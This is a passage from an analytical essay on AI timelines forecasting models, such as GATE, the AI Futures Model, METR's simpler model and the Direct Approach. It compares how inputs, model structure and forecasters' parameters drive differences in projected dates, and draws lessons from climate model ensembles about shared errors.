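*GATE* puts λ at about 0.4 when the input is research labour, an estimate based mainly on the chess program Stockfish. This makes the ratio 1.25, so growth gets about 6% faster with every doubling. But *GATE* measures research in dollars, and extra money buys proportionally less extra labour, so λ falls to 0.14 and the ratio to 0.44. Growth then slows by about 12% with every doubling. Keeping growth steady would require spending to rise almost fivefold each time efficiency doubled.

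The choice between these values depends partly on what AI replaces. If a company can turn money into research by running more copies of a model, the conversion from dollars to human labour no longer applies, and a λ close to the higher figure may be more realistic. Progress eventually slows with either value because *GATE* includes a maximum for software efficiency. Halfway to that maximum on a logarithmic scale, the growth rate is half what it would be without the maximum.

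In *GATE*, compute determines the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, which starts at 10%. Under the default settings, this share begins to rise when the effective compute of the largest training run reaches about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. It then gains about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase, reaching 100% at 10³⁶·⁵, a figure taken from Cotra. Letting a model think for longer can partly replace training, with 100 times the compute during use counting as ten times the training compute. Automation raises economic output, which an imaginary planner divides between consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption, so spending on AI is also an output of the model.

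The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025 version), from the group behind *AI 2027*, follows one leading developer instead of the whole economy. AI first automates coding, which lets the developer run experiments faster. AI then matches the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, it improves itself without human researchers. Better taste alone, without extra compute, can then accelerate progress if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

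This model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, proposes an alternative with eight:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of all research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. f is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of effective compute, C × S. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β has the same role as φ in *GATE*.

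Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of S. Once AI can do nearly all the tasks, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, where v is the steepness of the S-shaped curve. If labour and compute stay fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(αv−β), so the feedback accelerates growth only if αv is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the feedback always fades on its own, and growth stays fast only because compute and labour keep growing. Raising f from 50% to 99% puts 50 times as many people on each remaining task, but with α at 0.2 it speeds up research only 2.2-fold.

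Algorithmic progress in this model depends on spending, unlike in Mira and Tom's crude model. In this example, research labour doubles every year and the other parameters are near the middle of their ranges (α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7, β = 0.65). If compute grows fivefold a year, as Mira expects, and f stays constant, growth in software efficiency settles at about sevenfold a year. On Tom's path, where compute grows 1.6-fold a year, it settles at about twofold. Once AI does nearly all the research, these rates rise to about 11-fold and 2.4-fold, so automation adds much more when spending is high.

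Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model differ on whether AI can ever do all the work. In Kwa's model, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI can do all the coding at some finite level of effective compute. The two models also combine labour and compute differently. The AI Futures Project chose a CES form because Cobb-Douglas would allow unlimited progress from unlimited compute with a fixed workforce, which they found implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible. He also argues that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question, too little for the choice to matter much.

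### Extending a trend in ability

METR's time horizon allows a forecast with no compute in it at all. If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d days, it reaches a chosen length H after

d × log₂(H / H₀) days.

A time horizon of five hours at the start of 2026 has to double 8.6 times to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. At METR's long-run pace of 196 days per doubling, it reaches that length in August 2030. At the 89-day pace measured since 2024, it does so in early 2028. The modeller supplies the starting horizon, the doubling time and the horizon that counts as enough, and calculates only the date from them.

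Many forecasters doubt that the doubling time will stay constant. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. AI Futures Project therefore prefers a trend in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 196 days and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 3.2 years and becomes infinite after 5.4. The choice of H also matters less under this trend. Requiring 20,000 hours instead of 2,000 adds only about eight months, compared with 1.8 years under steady doubling.

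The two timelines models published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 build on trends like these to predict when AI will become a superhuman coder, able to outperform a leading company's best engineers. One extends the trend in time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The other extends the trend in scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, until AI reaches the top, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large bodies of code. Neither is a pure extrapolation, because both include AI speeding up research along the way. To predict what happens after that, *AI 2027* uses estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. Davidson and Houlden, who describe this method in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, rely more on estimates of the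 returns to software research.

The AI Futures Model, which replaced these, combines all three approaches. It uses the time-horizon trend, rather than Cotra's comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute a fully automated coder would need. It then applies the research feedback to work out when that much will be available. Its dates are therefore sensitive to the shape of the trend. METR notes that changing the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

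That is one reason Kwa left the time horizon out. He starts from a guess that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, equivalent to multiplying the workforce by 1.33 to 2. Researchers could improve on this guess by running trials with and without AI or by asking a developer's staff. It isn't clear that either method would give a narrower range than the time horizon does, because both the current speed-up and its future path are still poorly measured.

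Forecasters at the AI Futures Project don't treat the model's output as their final forecast. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model, and moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are a rough allowance for model uncertainty. The group's 2026 forecasts are also conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude scenarios in which a leading developer pauses for a long time.

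### Where inputs end and models begin

The table shows what each modeller has to supply. "Implicit" means a quantity affected the past trend but is not a separate part of the model.

| Quantity | Direct Approach | *GATE* | AI Futures Model | Plain time-horizon trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Input, with a ceiling | Calculated | Input, as part of a path for compute | Implicit |
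| Chip price-performance | Input | Calculated | Input, as part of the same path | Implicit |
| Training data | Part of the scaling law behind the requirement | Left out | Keeps pace with algorithms | Implicit |
| Algorithmic progress | Input | Calculated | Calculated | Implicit |
| Human research labour | Left out | Part of research spending | Input | Implicit |
| What counts as enough | Calculated from a scaling law and judgement | Input, from Cotra | Calculated from the time-horizon trend | Input |

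Algorithmic progress is an input to the Direct Approach but an output of *GATE* and the AI Futures Model, so the same disagreement about it can be classified differently even when forecasters' knowledge of algorithms is unchanged. Suppose Mira thinks algorithms will improve threefold a year and Tom thinks tenfold. In the Direct Approach, they can enter both rates and count the difference as input uncertainty. In *GATE*, neither can enter a rate, so they would have to explain their disagreement by choosing different values for the parameters λ and φ, and it would count as parameter uncertainty. If one of them preferred *GATE* and the other the AI Futures Model, it could count as model uncertainty.

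METR's simpler model calculates algorithmic progress, but it still relies on an estimate of the starting rate. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and chooses the constants to match. A threshold model uses such an estimate as a permanent growth rate, while this model uses it as the speed at which the feedback starts.

Anyone running a crossed design would have to decide which inputs the models should share. They could give the Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model the same paths for physical compute and human labour. The Direct Approach would not use the labour path, and each model would use its own rate of algorithmic progress, so any difference between those rates would count as model uncertainty. Alternatively, they could give both models the same path for algorithmic progress, but this would switch off the AI Futures Model's research feedback.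 *GATE* would need major changes to be included in either version, because its planner chooses the spending.

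## What happens when inputs or models are swapped?

Nobody seems to have published a study that runs independently built AI forecasting models on common inputs. Some researchers have put new inputs into an existing model, others have had several forecasters supply parameters to the same two models, and others have fitted several curves to one set of data. Each study covers only some of the combinations of inputs and models that a crossed design would test.

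### New inputs, same model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent several months forecasting catastrophic risks and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the other 89 were experts. Some of the questions covered quantities close to inputs of the threshold models: the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and how efficiently developers could train an image classifier.

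Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, put the tournament's answers into Epoch AI's model. A companion piece, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, does the same with Cotra's. In both cases the equations and the compute requirement stay fixed, and only the supply of effective compute changes. These are the inputs for Biological Anchors:

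| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46% chance that somebody can afford the necessary compute by 2050, and the median date is a little after 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance falls to 20% and the median is around 2090, so changing the inputs alone moves the median by somewhat less than 40 years. The optimistic ends of the superforecasters' ranges bring the median forward to about 2065, and the pessimistic ends push it past 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050 when she published the model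 and 2040 after an update in 2022, but those were her overall judgements, not the model's output.

Spending growth makes the most difference. If spending doubled every 8.4 years from $35 million, the largest training run of 2050 would cost only about $300 million. Many of the forecasters started from current costs and added a modest multiplier. Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay for a system that could transform the economy, eventually capping spending at 1% of GDP.

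Some of the differences in the table arise because the sources estimated different quantities, not because they disagree. The tournament's forecasters predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get, which she put at a factor of two to three. The forecasters also predicted progress on one image-recognition test, which may well be faster than progress towards something as general as transformative AI. Anyone who swaps inputs between studies has to adjust for these differences, and any error in the adjustments will look like input uncertainty.

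For the Direct Approach, the swap covers algorithms and spending but not hardware prices. The model draws its values at random, so the results are averages of five runs.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
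| Yearly growth in spending | 34%–91% | 6%–11% | 6%–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Using the superforecasters' inputs moves the median by 29 years, and using the experts' moves it by 16. Epoch AI's ranges are 80% intervals, while the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th, so the widths of the two sets of ranges aren't comparable. In a second table, Hadshar also gives Epoch AI's range for algorithms as 0.35 to 0.75. The superforecasters' range for algorithms is below both versions, while the experts' is below the second but slightly overlaps the first. For spending growth, both groups' ranges are far below Epoch AI's. Spending growth again matters most, closely followed by algorithms.

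The superforecasters expected algorithmic progress to halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years, a reduction of 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. This is faster than Cotra assumed but slower than anything in Epoch AI's range, so using their forecast makes Cotra's dates earlier and Epoch AI's later.

Putting the two exercises side by side gives something close to a two-by-two design:

| | Modeller's inputs, by 2050 | Superforecasters' inputs, by 2050 | Modeller's inputs, by 2100 | Superforecasters' inputs, by 2100 |
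|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | 46% | 20% | 78% | 60% |
| Direct Approach | 70% | 38% | 80% | 66% |

Under the variance formulas, inputs account for 65% of the variance in the chance that transformative AI will be affordable by 2050, models for 34% and interaction for 1%. For 2100, the inputs' share rises to 93% and the models' share falls to 6%. The models' estimates differ much less for 2100 than for 2050.

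These shares are only a rough guide. Cotra and Epoch AI started from different inputs, which explains some of the difference between the rows in the "modeller's inputs" columns. The superforecasters' columns are a fairer comparison, and in them the models are 18 percentage points apart for 2050. But only Biological Anchors used the tournament's hardware prices, and each model kept its own compute requirement, which another analyst might count as an input or a parameter.

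The superforecasters' own forecast was also far lower than either model's answer. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, was 3.75%. With their inputs, Biological Anchors gives about 35% and the Direct Approach 53%. With Epoch AI's defaults, the Direct Approach gives 76%, about 72 points above the superforecasters' median, and their views on spending and algorithms account for only 23 of those points. For the experts, whose median was 16%, inputs account for 11 of the 60 points. The rest of each gap must come from the compute requirement, doubts about the whole approach, or the survey's demanding definition. The definition can't explain all of it, because the superforecasters still gave only 13%, and the experts 25%, on a broader question about AI that could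 fully replace human labour.

### Several forecasters, two models

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, come closer to a crossed design. They ran the two models behind *AI 2027* with their own parameters, and one of them also with parameters from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. Both models forecast when a leading developer would first have a superhuman coder. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

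| Model | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | – | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | – | – |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

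FutureSearch has no result for the time-horizon model, and only Lifland has results for the versions he updated in May. Only the April results from Lifland and Jurkovic therefore allow a complete comparison of two forecasters across two models. The four medians are 2027, 2028, 2027 and 2027, and the formulas attribute exactly one third of their variance to forecasters, one third to models and one third to the interaction between them.

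That neat result comes from rounding to whole years. Lifland's unrounded medians are August 2027 and December 2028, 16 months apart, while Jurkovic's could fall anywhere in 2027. Depending on where they fall, the interaction could be close to zero or about two-thirds of the variance, so the published numbers don't support splitting the variance.

Comparing one row or one column at a time is more useful. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, changing the forecaster moves the median by up to five years. Keeping Lifland as the forecaster and changing the model moves it by 16 months. Both differences are small compared with the intervals, most of which span well over a decade, so most of the uncertainty comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about the parameters. Gillingham and colleagues found something similar for climate. However, the two *AI 2027* models have much in common, so comparing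 them can't show how far a very different model's forecasts would differ from theirs.

The benchmarks-and-gaps model also shows where the forecasters disagree, because they estimated each gap between the RE-Bench tasks and real work separately, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. For the gap in time horizon, which they could estimate from METR's data, FutureSearch gave a median of 12.7 months, less than Lifland's 18 and Jurkovic's 16. For the other gaps, such as working without outside feedback or handling large bodies of code, FutureSearch's medians add up to about 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated the gaps other than time horizon, cost and speed much less rigorously. FutureSearch's later date therefore comes mostly from the parts of the model with the least data behind them.

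All three overall judgements are later than the corresponding model results because the forecasters allowed for events outside the models. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, which discusses FutureSearch's forecast, notes that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Adjusting for outside events adds another kind of uncertainty that swapping parameters between the models can't measure.

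### When an input hardly matters

In the time-horizon model, Lifland and Jurkovic disagree about the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs on METR's tasks. Lifland's median is 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's is a month and a half. The difference is about 80-fold, or 6.3 doublings, which would take 28 months at their starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling. Both still got a median forecast in 2027.

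The accelerating trend, to which Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, explains much of this. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, which is ten times the first doubling time. It therefore passes any horizon a forecaster requires by then, whatever its starting value. The research speed-up in both models shortens this time further.

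Critics tested this by lowering the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. At a constant pace, making up the difference would take about 13 years. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon could do nothing useful, yet the model's most likely arrival date stayed around 2026 or 2027, though the median moved to 2035. The critics argued that an assumption with this much influence should appear at the front of the forecast, and that there was little evidence for it.

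Lifland replied that a shift in the median from 2027 to 2035 is large, but he agreed that the model behaves unreasonably when the horizon starts very low. He had chosen the chance of an accelerating trend based on the current horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lower that chance too. He also defended using judgement where data are scarce, because leaving out an important factor would bias the forecast too. He said that someone who ruled out an accelerating trend but accepted the rest of the model would still see a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

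Lifland is right that the inputs depend on each other, but this makes the model hard to use in a crossed design. If the organisers changed the starting horizon, they would also have to decide how the chance of acceleration should change with it, and that decision might affect the results more than the horizon itself. If they kept that chance fixed, the results would vary little and the study would report low input uncertainty, even though nobody had learned anything new about the input.

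The May update makes the chance of acceleration rise as the time horizon grows. Lifland reported the effect of each change on his median date, which gives a rough comparison between changing equations and changing inputs:

| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Chance of acceleration depends on the horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
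| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Larger starting share for software | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| New path for research labour | No change | 4 months later |
| New path for compute | No change | 2 months later |

A change to the equations had the largest effect in both models. New paths for labour and compute, the clearest examples of external inputs, made no difference to one model's forecast and delayed the other's by about six months. A bigger change to those paths might have mattered more, so this result reflects the particular updates Lifland made more than the general importance of compute. The individual effects don't add up to the total delays of 18 and 15 months, partly because each comes from a separate set of 5,000 random simulations.

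The AI Futures Model is also sensitive to the shape of the trend, and there is little data on exactly how growth in the time horizon might accelerate, as METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out.

### The same data, other curves

Time horizons are themselves the output of a statistical model, and forecasters who use them as inputs take on its assumptions. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry keeps the test results fixed and changes the curve that relates success to task length. METR normally uses a logistic curve,

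p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI system.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Each failure heavily penalizes a steep curve, so the fitted curve is flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon (the task length at which the system succeeds 80% of the time). Barry showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

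He then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Some used curves that allow for failures on easy tasks, some gave all AI systems the same slope, and some smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems vary less, because more of METR's tasks are long enough to be hard for them.

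Barry compared the effect of changing the curve with other sources of uncertainty:

| What changes | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% for recent systems |
| Only private tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent systems |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | Down perhaps 30% for leading systems, with 0% to 60% possible |
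| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |

Only the first row is clearly about the model; the others concern the data, and the sample of tasks matters most. METR has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so a handful of them can change the result. Most of Opus 4.6's 40% drop comes from leaving out the five RE-Bench tasks, on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

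METR's estimates of how long each task takes people are also noisy. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR had to rely on a researcher's estimate instead, the factor is four. The lengths of the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best systems.

METR's intervals already include uncertainty about the sample of tasks, and most of the alternative curves stay inside them. But the alternatives mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent systems and affect older ones less, so they tend to slow the estimated trend rather than just add random error around it. Suppose the newest system's horizon falls by 35% and that of a system from two years earlier stays the same. An 89-day doubling time then becomes about 96 days. Extrapolating from 12 hours to 2,000 hours takes 1.8 years with the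 original values and about four months longer with the revised ones. Using METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days instead of 89 adds more than two years to the original estimate. For a forecast of this kind, which years are extrapolated matters much more than which curve is used.

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The logistic curve with a common slope did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information. This test covers unseen tasks but not future systems. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) come closer to the forecasting problem by backtesting six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores. A backtest can show that one method has predicted better than another, but not whether the better method will keep working if spending or the pace of algorithmic progress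 moves outside the range in the data.

### People in place of models

A person's forecasts can also be used in place of a model. Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to forecast economic outcomes under the same scenarios of AI progress. Differences in their answers for one scenario therefore reflect disagreement about how AI affects the economy, not how fast it improves. If participants also say how likely each scenario is, researchers can separate the two kinds of disagreement by combining one person's probabilities with another's forecasts for each scenario.

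How much of a disagreement each swap explains can depend on the order of the swaps. Suppose Mira gives rapid AI progress a 60% chance and thinks it would raise economic growth to 6% a year, while Tom gives it 20% and thinks growth would reach only 3%. Both expect 2% growth if progress is slow. Mira's overall forecast is then 4.4% and Tom's is 2.2%. If Mira adopts Tom's probabilities first, her forecast falls by 1.6 points, and adopting his view of the effects lowers it by another 0.6. If she adopts his view of the effects first, her forecast falls by 1.8 points, and adopting his probabilities lowers it by another 0.4. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress therefore explains either 73% or 18% of the gap, depending on the order. The order matters because the two inputs interact: Mira and Tom disagree about growth only if progress is rapid, so the effect of that disagreement on the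 forecast depends on how likely rapid progress is. A study that reports only one split should describe how it handled this interaction.

Recruiting people is easier than building models, but people can't replace working models whose assumptions others can inspect and change. In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting has few independent models and little replication. Replication can matter even for a fairly simple program. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported that their code had miscalculated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, which shifted their model's median by about nine months. That is more than half the gap between Lifland's two models in April. A crossed design would have counted the shift as model uncertainty unless somebody had checked the code.

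## Do shared inputs make models agree too easily?

If the models all use data containing the same mistake, their forecasts can agree closely and still all be wrong in the same direction. The shared mistake adds nothing to the spread among the models, whereas a bug in one model's code would.

Several AI forecasts give similar dates, though for different milestones. In December 2025 AI Futures Project reported that *GATE* predicts AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2034. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, with updated inputs, predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If the growth of AI companies' revenue is extrapolated, it reaches $100 trillion a year at the end of 2031. The group's own model, with median parameters, predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, and METR's simpler model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research in 2032.

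### Sharing on purpose and by accident

A crossed design deliberately runs the models on the same scenarios, which makes it possible to measure how the models differ. If every model uses Mira's spending path and investors then cut funding, every projection will be too high, but the study allows for this if it also includes other paths.

Accidental sharing happens when modellers build or calibrate their models on the same data and nobody treats those data as an uncertain input. Mira and Tom did this when they both started from a time horizon of five hours. Suppose the true figure was four. Mira's projection should then have been 1,024 hours instead of 1,280, and Tom's 64 instead of 80. Both projections are 25% too high, but the ratio between them is 16 either way, so the variance on a logarithmic scale doesn't change. Adding a third model that also starts from five hours wouldn't reveal the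 mistake.

They could make the sharing deliberate by running both models with a starting horizon of four hours and again with five. The starting horizon would then be another input, with its own share of the variance. But they would only think to do this if they already doubted the figure.

### Counting models that share errors

Suppose the errors of n models each have variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs of errors is r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, all the models make the same error. The average of the models' results then has an error variance of

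σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For k models with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent models:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five models with r = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because k cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

Correlated errors also reduce the expected variance among the models' forecasts to (1 − r)σ², which is 40% of the error variance when r = 0.6. Anyone who treated the five models as independent and calculated the standard error of their average from that variance would get about a third of the true value.

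The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. Estimating r for AI models would take a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which doesn't exist yet. It is also unclear what r should be for independent models. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, explain that it should be zero if a perfect model could match the observations exactly. But if the observations contain chance variation that no model could predict, every model's error includes that variation. Two groups of climate researchers have therefore proposed 0.5 as the expected correlation for independent models. Similarly, one unexpectedly good year for AI could make every forecast too low, even if the forecasters shared no data.

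### Families of climate models

Climate research groups share ideas, test data and sometimes code. In 2011 and 2013, Reto Knutti and colleagues studied the effect of this sharing by grouping models according to the temperature and rainfall patterns they produced. In the resulting family tree, or "genealogy", models with common components tended to be close together. Abramowitz and colleagues report that Julien Boé later counted how many whole components, such as the atmosphere or the ocean, pairs of models shared, and found that even one identical component made their results measurably closer.

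A simple remedy is to average only a subset of the models. Suppose three of five models are exact copies and the other two are independent. Three of the ten pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the other seven have a correlation of 0, so r averages 0.3 and the five models count as about 2.3 independent ones. Dropping two of the copies leaves three independent models, which give a better average than all five.

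Abramowitz and colleagues recommend using one model per institution as a general rule, but they would drop a near-copy from another institution and keep models from the same institution that take clearly different approaches. They warn that the rule may stop working as institutions copy or jointly develop more of their models.

Another remedy is to give less weight to models with similar results. This makes the average worse when models agree because they are right, as they should where observations have established how a process works. Weighting and selection also depend on what the researcher tries to match. Nadja Herger and colleagues found in 2018 that the best subset of models changed with the variable, the observational dataset and whether they matched averages or trends. Choosing models by performance while ignoring their dependence could give a worse average than choosing at random.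 A later study, summarised by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes in *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, found that optimising for one variable made the results for others worse and the uncertainty range too narrow. Merging subsets optimised for different variables avoided both problems.

Researchers therefore need to test any such scheme out of sample. They can hold back part of the historical record, or they can let one model stand in for the real world. In the second test, they choose weights using that model's simulated past, check them against its simulated future, and repeat this with each of the other models. Herger and colleagues found that subsets chosen to match average temperatures still did well in the simulated twenty-first century, while those chosen to match temperature trends didn't. That is discouraging for AI forecasters, who mostly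 have trends to work with. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a scheme works, because the stand-in may share the other models' biases.

AI forecasting has much less historical data to hold back for testing. Thomas Kwa thinks a backtest of METR's simpler model is probably not feasible, because the main effect it models is AI automating research, which happened very little before 2025.

### When agreement is evidence

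*When Climate Models Agree* (2011), by the philosopher Wendy Parker, examines what agreement among climate models can establish. A result the models agree on is likely to be true if the set probably contains at least one model that is right about it, or if similar agreement has usually proved right in the past. Parker found that neither condition had been shown to hold for the climate models of the time. Agreement can also raise confidence in a result, but only to the extent that the models are more likely to agree on it if it is true than if it is false.

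Suppose five models all project that AI will automate coding by 2035, and each had an 80% chance of projecting this if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the models err independently, their agreement raises the probability from 50% to 99%, but if they always err together, it rises to only 73%, the same as with a single model.

Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent, though they say all of them have significant limitations. By Parker's test, the agreement strengthens the signal only if the methods would have been less likely to move together had the earlier dates been wrong. People who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets can read the same published models and METR's chart, so some of the movement may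 come from the same evidence being counted several times.

Agreement between related models can still help identify which details a conclusion doesn't depend on. Kwa built his simpler model from the AI Futures Model by removing the time horizon, full automation and the separate treatment of research taste, and concluded that the original's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement suggests that the broad conclusion doesn't depend on those three features. It is not evidence that the equations for research progress or the paths for compute after 2030 are right, because these are similar in both models. Kwa also makes a broader claim, that he expects "any reasonable timelines model" to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. He bases this on trying variations of these models, which can't show what an unrelated model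 would predict.

### Who borrows from whom

The table lists the main links among the AI models and estimates discussed so far. Most come from the modellers' own descriptions, but the statement that both *GATE* and the Full Takeoff Model used Cotra's method for their compute requirements comes from AI Futures Project.

| Shared source | Who uses it | What they take |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's compute data and trends | Epoch AI's model counts; Scher; *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*; METR's simpler model | Past training compute, or a growth rate consistent with Epoch AI's |
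| METR's time horizons | The *AI 2027* timelines models; the AI Futures Model; *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | A trend to extend, or a way to estimate what automated coding requires |
| The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues | Direct Approach; Ho and colleagues; Villalobos and colleagues | An equation, or the ratio of data to parameters |
| Cotra's method | *GATE*; Full Takeoff Model | The compute requirement |
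| The *AI 2027* group | Kumar and Manning; the AI Futures Model; METR's simpler model | Growth in compute, authors, or basic structure |

The list is probably incomplete, since modellers don't always record where a guess came from. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. But a citation alone doesn't pass on an error. *GATE* cites the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to support using effective compute as its main input, which is a much weaker link than taking numbers from the law.

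Some of these studies also share authors. Anson Ho worked on both the estimate of algorithmic progress in language models and the forecast of when text will run out. Eli Lifland worked on both the *AI 2027* timelines models and the AI Futures Model. Epoch AI compared two inputs to its model counts with forecasts by 13 of its staff. This was a reasonable check for careless errors, but people who work with the same database are likely to overlook the same things it does not capture.

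The rule of one model per institution would work poorly here without the exceptions. It would count METR's simpler model and the AI Futures Model separately, although one is based on the other. It would also keep only one of Epoch AI's Direct Approach and *GATE*, although they work very differently.

### One correction, several forecasts

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the 50% time horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less. The correction changes a simple extrapolation only modestly. Suppose a horizon of five hours becomes four, while the horizon of a system from two years earlier stays the same. An 89-day doubling time then becomes about 93 days, and the projected date for a 2,000-hour horizon becomes two months later.

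Anyone extrapolating the 50% series would need to make a similar correction. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, used METR's January figures to suggest a median of three years to AGI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also used the doubling time of the 50% horizon to revise a forecast, along with other evidence about new systems. Checking the figures against Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* database wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because Epoch AI takes them directly from METR.

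The AI Futures Model uses the 80% horizon, which the same mistake had made too short. Correcting the mistake lengthens the current horizon, which should make the forecast earlier. But it lengthens the horizons of older systems more, which makes the trend slower and the forecast later. The net effect depends on how the model weights the current horizon and the trend. METR's simpler model doesn't use time horizons, so the correction doesn't affect it. The same correction can therefore make some forecasts later, possibly make others earlier, and leave some unchanged.

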